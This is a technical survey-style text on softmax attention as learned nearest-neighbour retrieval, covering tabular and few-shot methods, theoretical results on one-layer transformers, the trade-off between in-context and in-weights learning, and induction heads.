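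For regression, the usual loss is the squared error $(y - \hat{y})^2$, and its gradient with respect to $s_i$ is $-2\alpha_i\,(y - \hat{y})(y_i - \hat{y})$. If the prediction is too low, training raises the scores of items whose labels are above the prediction and lowers the rest, in proportion to their weights. Susman, Suárez-Fariñas and Colonel (2025), in *Nearness of Neighbors Attention for Regression in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, worked out what this loss favours for any two neighbours when the other weights stay fixed. If both labels are on the same side of the query's label, the closer one should get all of their combined weight. If they are on opposite sides, their weights should be inversely proportional to their distances from it. For a flat that sold for €230,000, sales at €200,000 and €380,000 with weights of 5 to 1 give exactly the right average. The squared error is then zero even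 though one of those neighbours is a very different flat, because the loss constrains the neighbours only through their average.

### Why an item must not retrieve its own label

Most training sets serve as both the queries and the reference set. An item's distance to itself is zero, so if it can retrieve itself, its best match is its own key, which returns the correct label. With the Gaussian kernel at $\beta = 1$, a query of 1 puts 45% of its weight on its own key, and at $\beta = 25$ it puts practically all of it there. A model could bring its training loss close to zero by scaling up $A$, whatever the features and even with shuffled labels. It would learn to make the kernel extremely sharp, but nothing else that applies to new queries, whose labels are not in the set.

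The remedy is to leave the item out of its own lookup. Goldberger and colleagues set its weight to zero, which makes their objective a smooth version of leave-one-out accuracy. Susman and colleagues add minus infinity to its score before the softmax. An item that is alone in its class then has no neighbours with the right label, so its $p(y)$ is zero whatever the similarity function, and the logarithmic loss is infinite.

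### A similarity fitted to one dataset

The simplest use of this training signal is to fit a similarity function to a dataset and use the same data as the reference set. Goldberger and colleagues tested a function learned this way on six small datasets, averaging over 40 random splits. It classified held-out items at least as accurately as Euclidean distance and two other standard distances. They never saw test accuracy fall as the training objective rose, perhaps because the method learns only a single matrix, which limits overfitting.

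Ye and colleagues returned to the method twenty years later and changed one thing at a time. They ranked the versions by accuracy on the 27 classification datasets, next to a *multilayer perceptron*, a plain feed-forward network that makes no use of neighbours:

| Version | Average rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Original method | 4.40 |
| Allow more dimensions than the input has | 3.71 |
| Train with stochastic gradient descent | 3.30 |
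| Use the logarithmic loss | 3.19 |
| Predict with softmax weights instead of a vote among nearest neighbours | 2.96 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 3.00 |

The last change made prediction work the same way as training, and it made a linear similarity function perform about as well as a neural network. Ye and colleagues' full model, ModernNCA, replaces the matrix with a neural network and draws a random part of the data as the reference set for each training batch. They introduced sampling to save computation, but using 30% to 50% of the data also gave better predictions than using all of it. They think sampling makes the learned similarity more robust because it makes the training tasks harder and more varied.

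ModernNCA was significantly better than a multilayer perceptron on 61% of 300 datasets and worse on 15%. Against CatBoost, a leading method that combines many small decision trees, it won on 114 datasets, tied on 81 and lost on 105. A learned similarity is thus competitive with tree-based methods, but not clearly better, on tabular data, where neural networks had long trailed them.

Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2023), in *TabR*, started from the opposite end. They put an attention lookup inside a feed-forward network and asked which features of attention helped. The table shows the error on California housing prices and the accuracy on a dataset of forest types:

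| Version | Housing error (lower is better) | Forest accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, no lookup | 0.499 | 96.3% |
| Standard dot-product attention, without labels in the values | 0.484 | 95.7% |
| Labels added to the values | 0.489 | 96.0% |
| One map for queries and keys, scored by squared distance | 0.418 | 97.2% |
| Values corrected for the difference between query and key | 0.408 | 97.5% |
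| Final model, TabR | 0.403 | 97.3% |

Adding the labels made almost no difference while the similarity was a dot product with separate query and key matrices. The lookup began to improve performance when the similarity was changed to a distance in a shared space. Removing the labels, the shared map or the distance brought performance back to about the level of the plain network. Tsai and colleagues found hardly any difference between a Gaussian and an exponential dot-product kernel on translation and text prediction, so the choice of similarity function seems to matter more for tables than for text.

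The final model also leaves each item out of its own lookup. This worked better on average, but Gorishniy and colleagues made the change together with another, so its separate effect is unclear. On 43 mid-sized tasks, with both methods tuned and ensembled, TabR beat the tree-based method XGBoost on 26, tied on 14 and lost on 3. Retrieval did not help on every dataset.

Non-Parametric Transformers (2021) pass an entire training table through several layers of attention between rows, but this more elaborate attention barely improved on a multilayer perceptron. In tests by Gorishniy and colleagues on 11 datasets, they had an average rank of 3.6 (lower is better), against 3.7 for the perceptron and 1.3 for TabR, which uses a single lookup with one head.

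Craig and colleagues take the label information from a separate model instead of training the scores through the softmax. In the simplest variant, the score is $x^\top W x_i$, where $W$ is a diagonal matrix of the absolute coefficients from a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. A column that does not help predict the label gets a coefficient near zero and so has little effect on the score. A diagonal matrix cannot represent interactions between columns, so all their experiments use a random forest instead. The score of two rows is then the share of the forest's trees that put both in the same leaf.

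The method then uses the weights to fit a separate lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, for each query. Craig and colleagues blend its prediction with that of a global lasso fitted to all the data. On 12 public regression datasets, the blend's squared error was 0.2% to 94% lower than the global lasso's on 11 and almost the same on the other. The blend was the best of the tested methods on four datasets. Nearest neighbours with an ordinary distance did worse than the global lasso on six.

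These gains come from local fitting and supervised similarity together, and the comparison with the lasso cannot show how much each contributes. The weights are also rather flat at the default temperature. Because leaf shares lie between 0 and 1, the best match gets at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of a row that never shares a leaf with the query.

Susman and colleagues apply the idea to images, audio and text. They take a pretrained network and replace its final *dense layer* (a linear map from the last vector to the prediction) with a softmax over negative distances. During training, the other items in the batch are the reference set. They also add a learned mask, SoftStep, which multiplies each item's softmax numerator by a number between 0 and 1. *SoftStep* (2025) describes this as a smooth interpolation between rejecting a neighbour and keeping it in full. In the most flexible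 version, the network sets the shape of the mask separately for each query, so the number of neighbours used can vary by query.

Across ten regression datasets, including bone age from X-rays and steering angles from road images, the lookup had a median squared error 32.2% below that of the dense layer. The dense layer was a weak baseline on some datasets. On house prices, its error was 303, against 13.2 for the lookup, but running nearest neighbours on the dense model's vectors reduced it to 20.0. Compared with that stronger baseline, the median reduction over the ten datasets is about 28%. Ordinary nearest neighbours on the vectors trained with the lookup did about as well as the lookup itself and had the best score on six datasets. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from how the training signal arranges the vectors, and less from the mask at prediction time. There is less evidence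 for the mask, since Susman and colleagues ran the ablation only on the bone-age data.

### A similarity learned across many small tasks

A similarity function fitted to one dataset may be of little use on another. A model that has learned to tell apart cats and dogs has had no reason to separate lorries from buses. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, addressed this by making each training step a small task of its own, called an *episode*:

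1. Draw a few classes at random, for example five.
2. Draw a few labelled examples of each class to serve as the reference set.
3. Draw a separate batch of items from the same classes to serve as queries.
4. Predict the queries' labels by softmax attention over the reference set, and adjust the network to reduce the error.

The next episode uses other classes. Because the queries are separate from the reference set, no item can retrieve its own label. At test time, the model gets a reference set of classes absent from training and predicts without changing its weights.

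A model could still memorise that cats always have label 1. To prevent this, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which trained Matching Networks for its own experiments, randomly reassigned the labels to the classes after every update. The network's weights then hold no fixed link between a class and its label, so the model has to get the label from the reference set.

Matching Networks measure the similarity of two examples by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, they chose correctly among 20 new characters 93.8% of the time after seeing one drawing of each, compared with 88.0% for the best earlier method. On ImageNet photographs, with five new classes and one example of each, they reached 93.2%, compared with 87.6% for nearest neighbours on the vectors of Inception, a standard image classifier.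 These were leading results in 2016 and are now of historical interest.

In a harder version of the ImageNet experiment, Vinyals and colleagues removed all 118 dog classes from training and then tested the model on telling dog breeds apart. Matching Networks scored 58.8%, slightly below the 59.8% of the Inception vectors it started from. They suspected that the training episodes caused the drop, because classes drawn at random are seldom as alike as two breeds of dog. The similarity learned across tasks transferred to new classes, but only when those classes were about as hard to tell apart as the ones in training.

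Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, simplified the lookup by replacing the keys of each class with their average, the class's *prototype*. The softmax then runs over the squared distances from the query to the prototypes. With one example per class, this is the same as a Matching Network with the same distance. With several examples, the gradient differs because the right label now has only one key. The gradient for that key's score is $\alpha_y - 1$, so the right prototype gets a strong gradient when it is far from the query, even though it has almost no weight. The drawback is that a class with two separate clusters has a prototype somewhere between them.

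On miniImageNet, a smaller set of photographs, Prototypical Networks reached 49.4% accuracy on five new classes with one example per class and 68.2% with five, compared with 43.6% and 55.3% for Matching Networks. Two training choices account for much of the gain, and one is the number of classes per episode. Snell and colleagues found that training on episodes with 20 classes worked better than training on episodes with five, even when the test had five classes. They suggest that more classes force the model to make finer distinctions, which fits the failure on dog breeds. A possible reason is that a wrong-label item contributes to the gradient in proportion to its weight, and a larger episode is more likely to include a class that is hard to tell from the right one.

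Replacing cosine similarity with squared Euclidean distance also improved both kinds of network. Snell and colleagues attribute this to the mean being the point with the smallest total squared distance to the examples it averages, which does not hold for cosine distance. The narrow range of cosine scores, from −1 to 1, may also matter. Without a temperature, one example can have at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. With one example per class, even a perfect similarity function could then give the right label at most 65% of the weight for five classes and 28% for 20. Training would therefore keep adjusting the model on examples it already classifies correctly.

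Attentive Neural Processes (2019) apply this kind of training to regression. Each task is a different function, with some of its known points as the reference set and others as queries. When Gorishniy and colleagues tried the method on five separate tables, it clearly beat a multilayer perceptron on only one. The method was designed to learn from many different tasks, but a single table provides only one. Pretrained tabular models get that variety by training on very many tables. *In-Context Learning of Soft Nearest Neighbor Classifiers for Intelligible Tabular Machine Learning* (Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger, 2025) combines in-context learning with a soft nearest-neighbour prediction of the kind described here.

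### A similarity borrowed from another model

Some systems skip training the similarity function. The Inception baseline did this, since its network had learned to classify images, not to compare them. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) did the same with text. Its nearest-neighbour language model takes an already trained language model and stores a large collection of passages as keys and values. Each key is the model's vector for a stretch of text, and each value is the word that came next. To predict a word, the system finds the stored vectors nearest to the current one, turns their distances into weights, and mixes the resulting distribution over words with the language model's own.

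Khandelwal and colleagues' method, using the language model's training text as the reference set, reached a perplexity of 15.79 on WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. This was 2.9 points lower than the model alone, with no further training. The method helped most with rare patterns such as factual knowledge. They also adapted the model to a new subject area by swapping the reference set.

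One reason to expect a borrowed similarity to work here is the way language models are trained. A language model usually predicts the next word by a softmax over dot products between its vector for the text so far and a vector for each word. When the same word follows two passages, training moves both of their vectors towards that word's vector, which also tends to bring the two passages close to each other. This signal resembles the one a trained lookup would get, although no passage serves as a key during the language model's training.

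The original training does not set how sharp the lookup should be. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found that tuning this sharpness, through the softmax temperature, was crucial to the gains. An approximate search for neighbours also generalised better than an exact one, possibly because its errors act as a form of regularisation. Combining two of the language model's internal representations, without any retrieval, recovered 55% of the improvement.

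## Which prediction rule training produces

A softmax attention layer can act as a nearest-neighbour rule, a plain average of all the labels, or anything in between, depending on its similarity function and sharpness. The gradients above show which way each training step pushes the scores, but not which rule training eventually produces. Theorists have proved this result for a single attention layer trained on simple data.

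### Nearest neighbours on a sphere

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, built each training task from $N$ reference points drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. Each point has a random label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The query is a point on the same sphere, and its correct label is defined as that of the nearest reference point. The labels are redrawn for every task, so the weights have no fixed labels to memorise. Labels of nearby points are independent, so averaging over several neighbours only makes predictions worse.

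Li and colleagues studied how gradient descent trains a single softmax attention layer to reduce squared error. They fixed the value matrix so that it passes the labels through unchanged, and merged the query and key matrices into a single trainable matrix $W$. The loss is non-convex in $W$, so gradient descent could get stuck in local minima or flat regions, and the standard convergence proofs do not apply.

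Symmetry makes the problem tractable. At the start, $W$ is zero except for one entry, which gives the query a large negative score against itself. (The query sits in the sequence with a label of 0, so any weight on itself would pull the prediction towards zero.) Rotating all the points leaves the task unchanged, so no direction can matter more than another, and the part of $W$ that compares positions stays a multiple of the identity matrix throughout training. The random labels leave the other entries at zero. With 16 dimensions, $W$ has 18 × 18 = 324 entries, yet two numbers describe its whole course: a multiplier $\xi_1$ on the dot products and a penalty $\xi_2$ on the query's match with itself. The prediction for a query $x_q$ is

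$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_{j} \exp(\xi_1\, x_j \cdot x_q)\, y_j}{\sum_{j} \exp(\xi_1\, x_j \cdot x_q) + \exp(\xi_1 - \xi_2)}.$$

All the keys have the same length, so this is Gaussian kernel regression with sharpness $\xi_1$, plus one extra term in the denominator for the query itself.

The loss is still non-convex in these two numbers, but we can follow the path that gradient descent takes. The penalty $\xi_2$ rises at every step, ever more slowly but without limit. The sharpness $\xi_1$ also rises, and slows down whenever it gets close to $\xi_2$. As both grow, the sharpness moves all the weight to the nearest point, the penalty removes the extra term, and the loss goes to zero. The proof requires a large enough initial penalty and at least on the order of $\sqrt{d}\log d$ reference points. In experiments, Li and colleagues replaced the special starting point with random weights and used ordinary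 stochastic gradient descent. The layer still converged to the nearest-neighbour rule, but more slowly for larger $d$ and $N$.

A second theorem concerns tasks unlike those in training. The points may now sit anywhere on the sphere, for example in clusters, and the labels may depend on position and take any value up to a size $R$. After $T$ training steps, the expected squared difference between the layer's prediction and the nearest neighbour's label is at most of the order of

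$$\inf_{\delta}\left\{R^2N^2\,T^{-c\,\delta} + R^2\,P(\text{margin} < \delta)\right\},$$

where $c$ depends on $N$ and $d$. The *margin* is the gap in squared distance between the nearest reference point and the closest point with a different label. If every test query has a margin of at least some fixed $\delta$, the second term vanishes and the layer approaches the nearest-neighbour rule as training goes on, whatever the distribution.

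The power of $T$ arises because the sharpness $\xi_1$ grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. A rival at margin $\delta$ has $\exp(-\xi_1\delta/2)$ times the weight of the nearest point, which is a power of $T$ if $\xi_1$ grows like $\log T$. Near-ties therefore take many more steps to resolve. With 64 reference points, 63 of them rivals at a margin of 0.1, the sharpness must reach about 175 before the rivals' combined weight falls to 1% of the nearest point's. At a margin of 0.01 it must reach 1,750, which takes the tenth power of the number of steps if growth is logarithmic. In the experiments, the error on shifted tasks with a margin of 0.1 fell much faster than the training loss, because the training tasks included near-ties.

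The theorem covers large changes in the data, but it assumes that every input lies on the unit sphere. Off the sphere, keys would differ in length, and the factor in dot-product attention that depends on key length would give long keys more weight than keys closer to the query. The very high sharpness that training produces would make that error worse.

### Voting among several neighbours

A vote among the nearest three or five points is less sensitive to a single unusual label than a prediction from the nearest neighbour alone. Wu and Cao (2026) proved in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction…* that a single attention layer cannot compute such a vote in one pass for any odd number of voters from 3 to N − 2, where N is the number of reference items.

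A small case with five reference items and a vote among the nearest three shows the idea of the proof. Item A is nearest to the query, then B, then C, with D and E further away. If A is red and B and C are blue, blue must win, so the weights of B and C together must exceed A's. If D and E then move closer to the query than A, while A, B and C stay where they are, A becomes the third-nearest item and B and C no longer count. When D and E have different labels, A's label must decide the outcome, so A's weight must exceed the weights of B and C together. But in a single pass, an item's weight before normalisation depends on its own key and label, not on how many other items are closer. The weights of A, B and C are therefore the same in both arrangements, so the two requirements contradict each other.

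The same layer can compute the vote over several passes. Each item carries a marker vector orthogonal to all the other markers. In the first pass, the layer retrieves the nearest item and adds its label and marker to the query's vector. In the next pass, an item's score is $\alpha$ times its similarity to the query plus $\beta$ times the overlap between its marker and the markers collected so far, with $\beta$ close to $-2\alpha$. If three items have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, their scores divided by $\alpha$ after the first pass are −1.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so the layer retrieves the second item next. A penalty of $2\alpha$ is always enough, because similarities on a unit sphere lie between −1 and 1. After $K$ passes, the query's vector holds the sum of the nearest $K$ labels, and the sign of that sum is the result of the vote.

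Gradient descent finds these settings when the training signal covers only the first step. Wu and Cao prove that, when both parameters start at zero, $\alpha$ goes to infinity, $\beta$ to minus infinity and their ratio to −2. The penalty develops in the first step because the query, which also carries a marker, must not retrieve itself. When the layer is applied for several steps, the same penalty stops it from retrieving an item twice. In a test with 20 reference items in 10 dimensions, step-by-step voting approached 100% accuracy for one, three and five neighbours, while layers trained to give the three- or five-neighbour vote in one pass were much less accurate.

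The training target in this proof includes the nearest item's marker as well as its label, so it identifies which item to retrieve and provides more supervision than the label alone. The negative result rules out only exactly equal votes for the nearest $K$ items in one pass. At moderate sharpness, one pass can still average over several neighbours, which is often enough for noisy data.

### Sharpness that matches the training functions

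In the tasks of Li and colleagues, a label may flip from one point to the next, so the best sharpness is infinite. If every training function were constant and the labels noisy, the best sharpness would be zero, because a plain average of all the labels cancels the most noise. Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024) worked out the intermediate cases in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*.

They measure how fast a function varies by its *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the largest change in the label per unit of distance. Each task has $n$ examples on a sphere, with label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the labels come from a random function with a constant of at most $L$. The similarity that minimises the training loss again has a single free number, the sharpness $w$. For functions made of two linear pieces, it satisfies

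$$\Omega\!\left(\Lambda^{1/(d+2)}\right) \le |w| \le O\!\left(\Lambda^{2/(d+2)}\right), \qquad \Lambda = \frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

A sharper lookup works better when the functions are steeper, because a distant example is a worse guide to the label at the query. It also works better with more examples, because some are likely to be very close to the query. With more noise, a broader average works better. The best sharpness depends only weakly on steepness. In five dimensions, making the functions ten times as steep raises the lower bound on sharpness by a factor of 1.9 and the upper bound by a factor of 3.7.

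The theorem describes the best possible setting but does not prove that gradient descent reaches it. In experiments with a standard optimiser, however, the learned sharpness rose with $L$ and $n$ and fell with increasing noise, as predicted.

A layer of this kind learns little about its training functions beyond how fast they vary. Collins and colleagues trained three layers on linear, two-piece and cosine functions with the same Lipschitz constant $L$, and each did about as well on the other two kinds of function as on its own. On cosine functions with $L = 1$, a layer trained on linear functions with $L = 1$ did well, while layers trained on cosine functions with $L = 0.1$ or $L = 10$ did badly. The layer trained on flatter functions averages over too wide a neighbourhood and blurs the curve, and the layer trained on steeper ones relies on too few examples and copies their noise. Collins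 and colleagues prove that both errors are unavoidable when the mismatch is large. In the estate agent example, a model trained on markets where prices rise gently with floor area would smooth away real differences in a city where they rise steeply, even though those differences appear in its price list.

Training can also determine how much weight the similarity function gives each input direction. If all the training functions depend on the same few directions, the best similarity function ignores the others. The proof covers only noiseless labels or reference sets of two examples, but in experiments with 10 input dimensions, two of which mattered, layers given 50 reference examples also found the right two. If a new task depends on a direction that the layer has learned to ignore, the layer cannot use it.

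These results depend on the softmax. *Linear attention* uses the raw scores as weights, so scaling up all the scores does not change their proportions, and the layer has no sharpness to adjust. Collins and colleagues prove that linear attention's error on the two-piece functions is at least of order $L^2$, however many examples it gets.

### How many examples and how many tasks

Most real inputs have many features that vary together, so they occupy a small part of the space they are recorded in. For a flat, number of rooms, floor area and heating costs are three columns but largely one quantity. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, analysed inputs that have $D$ coordinates but lie on a smooth surface of a lower dimension $d$. They constructed a five-layer transformer that computes Gaussian kernel regression exactly. From this construction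 they derived a bound on the error of the best-fitting transformer after training on $M$ tasks with $n$ examples each. Apart from constants and logarithms, the squared error is at most

$$\frac{nD^3}{\sqrt{M}} + n^{-\frac{2a}{2a+d}},$$

where $a$, between 0 and 1, measures how smooth the functions are.

The second term is the error from having few examples in the prompt, and its exponent contains $d$ instead of $D$. For functions with $a = 1$ on a two-dimensional surface, halving this term takes four times as many examples. With $D = 100$ in the exponent instead, it would take about $2 \times 10^{15}$ times as many.

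The first term, which bounds the error from having few training tasks, is much less informative. With 100 examples, 10 coordinates and a constant of about one, it falls below 1 only after ten billion training tasks. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the error started far below the bound and at first fell with the number of tasks at about the predicted rate. The bound also applies to the network with the lowest training error, which gradient descent may not find.

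Shen and colleagues compared a trained network's final attention scores with a Gaussian kernel, using random smooth functions on an ordinary sphere. The average correlation was 0.86 with four examples in the prompt, 0.75 with eight, 0.69 with 16 and 0.67 with 32. The result for four examples is weak evidence because four scores can easily correlate with the kernel by chance, and about 8% of those prompts gave a negative correlation. The correlation at 32 examples is lower but less likely to be due to chance. The trained network evidently gives more weight to nearer examples but does not reproduce this particular kernel.

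### Fixed features and learned features

Kernel regression on the raw inputs uses only the smoothness of the tasks and ignores any other structure they may share. Suppose that in every city, a flat's price is given by the same curve applied to a weighted sum of its features, but the weights differ from city to city. A predictor that has already learned the curve needs to estimate only the weights from a new city's list of sales.

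*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two predictors on tasks of this form. The *kernel learner* expands each input into a fixed set of features, here all the linear and quadratic terms, and applies attention to the expanded vectors. With 32 inputs, these vectors have length 559. The *feature learner* applies attention to the raw inputs and then passes the result through a learned curve. Both use linear attention instead of softmax, so they combine labels without normalising the kernel weights.

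The training prompts came from a pool of only 24 tasks, and each contained 1,024 examples. The table shows the squared error on those tasks and on new ones, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1:

| Training prompts | Predictor | Error on the 24 training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | Feature learner | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| 36,864 | Kernel learner | 0.088 | 0.675 |
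| 1,200,000 | Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| 1,200,000 | Kernel learner | 0.037 | 0.657 |

With ample data, the kernel learner does slightly better on tasks it has seen, because it has far more parameters to store them in, but much worse on new tasks. Enlarging the pool of tasks removes its advantage on the seen tasks.

The two also need different numbers of examples in the prompt. To pick up the quadratic part of the curve, the kernel learner needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, which is 1,024 for 32 inputs. The feature learner needs only on the order of $d$ if the curve has a linear part, because that is enough to find the weights and the curve then supplies the rest. However, the feature learner's curve suits the prompt length used in training, so its predictions can get worse at other lengths, whereas the kernel learner always gains from more examples.

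Even after more than a million prompts, the feature learner's error was nearly eight times as high on new tasks as on its 24 training tasks. With so few tasks, the predictor had evidently stored part of the answer in its weights and used it along with the examples in the prompt.

### Lookup or memory

In the proofs about a single softmax layer, the labels follow a new function in every task, so a model has to consult the reference set. In much real data, labels change less from task to task. The word "chien" means "dog" in nearly every text that contains it, so a language model can either find the translation in its prompt or remember it from training. Researchers call the first strategy in-context learning and the second *in-weights learning*. The rest of this section calls them lookup and memory.

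*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which both strategies work. It used the 1,623 characters of Omniglot, with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a query drawing. Unlike in Matching Networks, each character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the query's character appeared three times among the eight examples, as did one other character, so the model could not answer by picking the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the characters were chosen at random and the query usually had no match among the examples.

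Two tests distinguished the strategies. The lookup test gave the model four examples each of two characters it had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned to the characters at random. The model could find the answer only in the examples, and guessing would score 50%. The memory test used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the examples, so the model could answer only from its weights.

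Several properties of the data moved a 12-layer transformer towards lookup:

- **Bursts.** The more of the sequences were bursty, the better the model did on the lookup test and the worse on the memory test.
- **Many classes.** Going from 100 characters to 1,600 improved lookup, as did going to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings. Each character then appears less often, but this does not fully explain the effect: the model with 1,600 characters memorised labels more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each.
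- **Unstable labels.** Lookup improved when a character could have several labels, as long as it kept the same one within a sequence.
- **Variation within a class.** A model that always saw the same drawing of a character relied more on memory than one that saw 20 different drawings.

Learning lookup required both bursts and a large number of classes. Recurrent networks with as many parameters never learned it on the same data, so the architecture mattered too. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) also found that increasing the number of rare classes strengthened lookup in synthetic data.

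In these experiments, lookup and memory traded off, although language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both from one model by making some characters much more common than others. When a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, roughly as for words in many languages, the model memorised the ten most common characters but never the rare ones, and still did well on the lookup test. With a stronger skew, lookup declined.

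### Why lookup appears suddenly

Lookup tends to appear abruptly in training, after a long stretch in which the loss hardly moves. Researchers trace it to an *induction head*, a circuit that spans two attention layers. In a sequence of drawings and labels, a head in the first layer copies information about each drawing to the label that follows it. A head in the second layer then compares the query drawing with the information copied to each label position and returns the label that followed a similar drawing. The second head's keys therefore hold the earlier drawings, and its values hold their labels.

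Reddy studied induction heads in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning…* (2023). According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Reddy modeled an induction head with only three parameters, which set the attention scores directly. The 2025 paper also found that induction heads take longer to emerge when training sequences are longer.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) proposes that the plateau occurs because several parts of the circuit must work before any of them is useful. Suppose the strength of a circuit is the product of the strengths of three parts. Raising one part by 0.1 increases the product by about 0.08 when all three start at 0.9, but by only 0.001 when they start at 0.1, which hardly changes the loss. The gradient is therefore small while all the parts are weak, so training progresses very slowly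 at first and speeds up as they grow together.

### How lookup fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the Omniglot experiment but trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as the original runs. Every training sequence was bursty, so the model could solve it by lookup. Accuracy on the lookup test rose and then declined, while accuracy on the memory test rose slowly. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed that the model was getting worse at lookup.

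Chan and colleagues had already seen lookup fade when some training sequences contained no match for the query. That decline is easy to explain, because lookup cannot solve those sequences. But its decline on data it solves completely was surprising.

Making the model deeper did not help consistently, and an 18-layer model had a lower peak than a 12-layer one. Adding characters or adding drawings per character raised the peak, but the decline became gentler with more characters and steeper with more drawings of each. When Singh and colleagues held the total at 256,000 drawings, training on 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each preserved lookup better than training on 1,600 characters with 160 each. A moderate skew in character frequencies delayed both the peak and the decline, but under an extreme skew lookup never appeared. The pattern also held when clusters of word vectors from the LLaMA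 language models replaced the drawings.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, reduced the decline and may have eliminated it, at least up to a certain strength. Singh and colleagues relate this to *grokking*, in which a network that has memorised its training data switches to a general solution after long training. Here the network instead switches from a general rule to a specific one.

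### The hybrid that replaces lookup

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside the network to find out what takes over. They reproduced the decline in a transformer with just two attention layers, trained on 12,800 characters. Each sequence had two labelled drawings, one of them of the query's character, followed by the query. They then used four tests. In the table, a character X always had label 24 in training and a character Y always had label 25, and the query is a drawing of X:

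| Test | Examples in the prompt | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | X and Y, with the labels 0 and 1 | Reading the pairing in the prompt |
| Memory | Two other characters with their usual labels | Recalling 24 with no help from the prompt |
| Hybrid | Two other characters, one of them with label 24 | Recalling 24 and finding it in the prompt |
| Flip | X with label 25, Y with label 24 | 25 if the network uses lookup, 24 if it recalls |

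The network barely beat chance on pure memory throughout training. Early on, it followed the pairing in the prompt. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, lookup and the hybrid coexisted, with the balance shifting steadily towards the hybrid. By the end, the network scored 98.7% on the hybrid test, where guessing gives 50%, and in the flip test it always gave the label from training. It had learned to attend to the remembered label in the prompt, whichever drawing it followed, and copy it. If that label was absent, the network could not reliably give the answer.

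The two strategies differ only in the key. In both, the query comes from the new drawing and the value is a label. Under lookup, the key at a label's position represents the drawing before it, so attention compares the query with the reference examples. Under the hybrid, the key represents the label itself, and the weights store which drawings go with which labels. Singh and colleagues suspect that the network turns each label into something like a prototype of its class, though they could not verify this directly.

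Experiments that swap layers between stages of training support this account. Putting the final version of the second layer into networks from earlier in training hardly changed their behaviour, except at the very beginning. Freezing the first layer stopped the shift from lookup to the hybrid. The change is in the first-layer heads, which stop copying information from the previous position and attend to their own position instead.

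This makes attention weights harder to interpret. When each character in the prompt has its usual label, both strategies put the weight on the same label and output a weighted average of labels. Someone who saw 90% of the weight on one example might conclude that the model found that example similar to the query, when the model had instead recognised the label and ignored the example. Only a prompt that breaks the usual pairing of characters and labels can distinguish the two strategies.

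The shared second layer may also explain why lookup appears at all, given that the hybrid eventually replaces it. Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data whose labels changed with every sequence, so that only lookup worked. The loss stayed on a plateau for a long time, but when they gave the network the finished second layer of a hybrid network, it learned lookup quickly. On ordinary bursty data, the hybrid slowly builds a layer that lookup can use, and lookup emerges first because it needs less training. Once the hybrid is complete, however, lookup does not emerge. This may explain why Chan and colleagues found no lookup with some kinds of data, if recall formed too quickly there.

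Lookup also relies on a noisier match than the hybrid does. It must recognise that two drawings by different people show the same character, while the hybrid matches a drawing to a label that never varies. When Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the matching example in the prompt identical to the query, lookup persisted to the end of training. With the same change, lookup also showed no sign of decline in the 12-layer model from the 2023 experiments. That evidence is less complete, because lookup fades so slowly in the larger model that it had not disappeared even without the change.

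Real reference sets seldom contain an exact copy of the query, so when labels keep a fixed meaning throughout training, lookup is likely to remain weaker than recall over very long runs. Reassigning the labels for every task, as *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* did for Matching Networks, prevents the model from relying on recall, but it also removes the help that recall gives lookup early in training.

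## How language models look up labels in a prompt

Training does not teach a language model what an invented label such as "foo" means in a particular prompt, so the model has to get the meaning from the examples. Researchers have traced this lookup inside models with a few billion parameters. Their accounts start from the induction head, the two-layer circuit that appears suddenly during training in small models.

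### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how this circuit completes a repeated pattern in text. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If a text mentions "Marta Ruiz", the first head marks the position of "Ruiz" as coming after "Marta". When "Marta" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, finds that position and copies "Ruiz" into the prediction. Because this works for any pair of tokens, researchers can detect induction heads by giving a model a random sequence twice and measuring how much attention each head, at each token in the second copy, puts on the token that followed it in the first.

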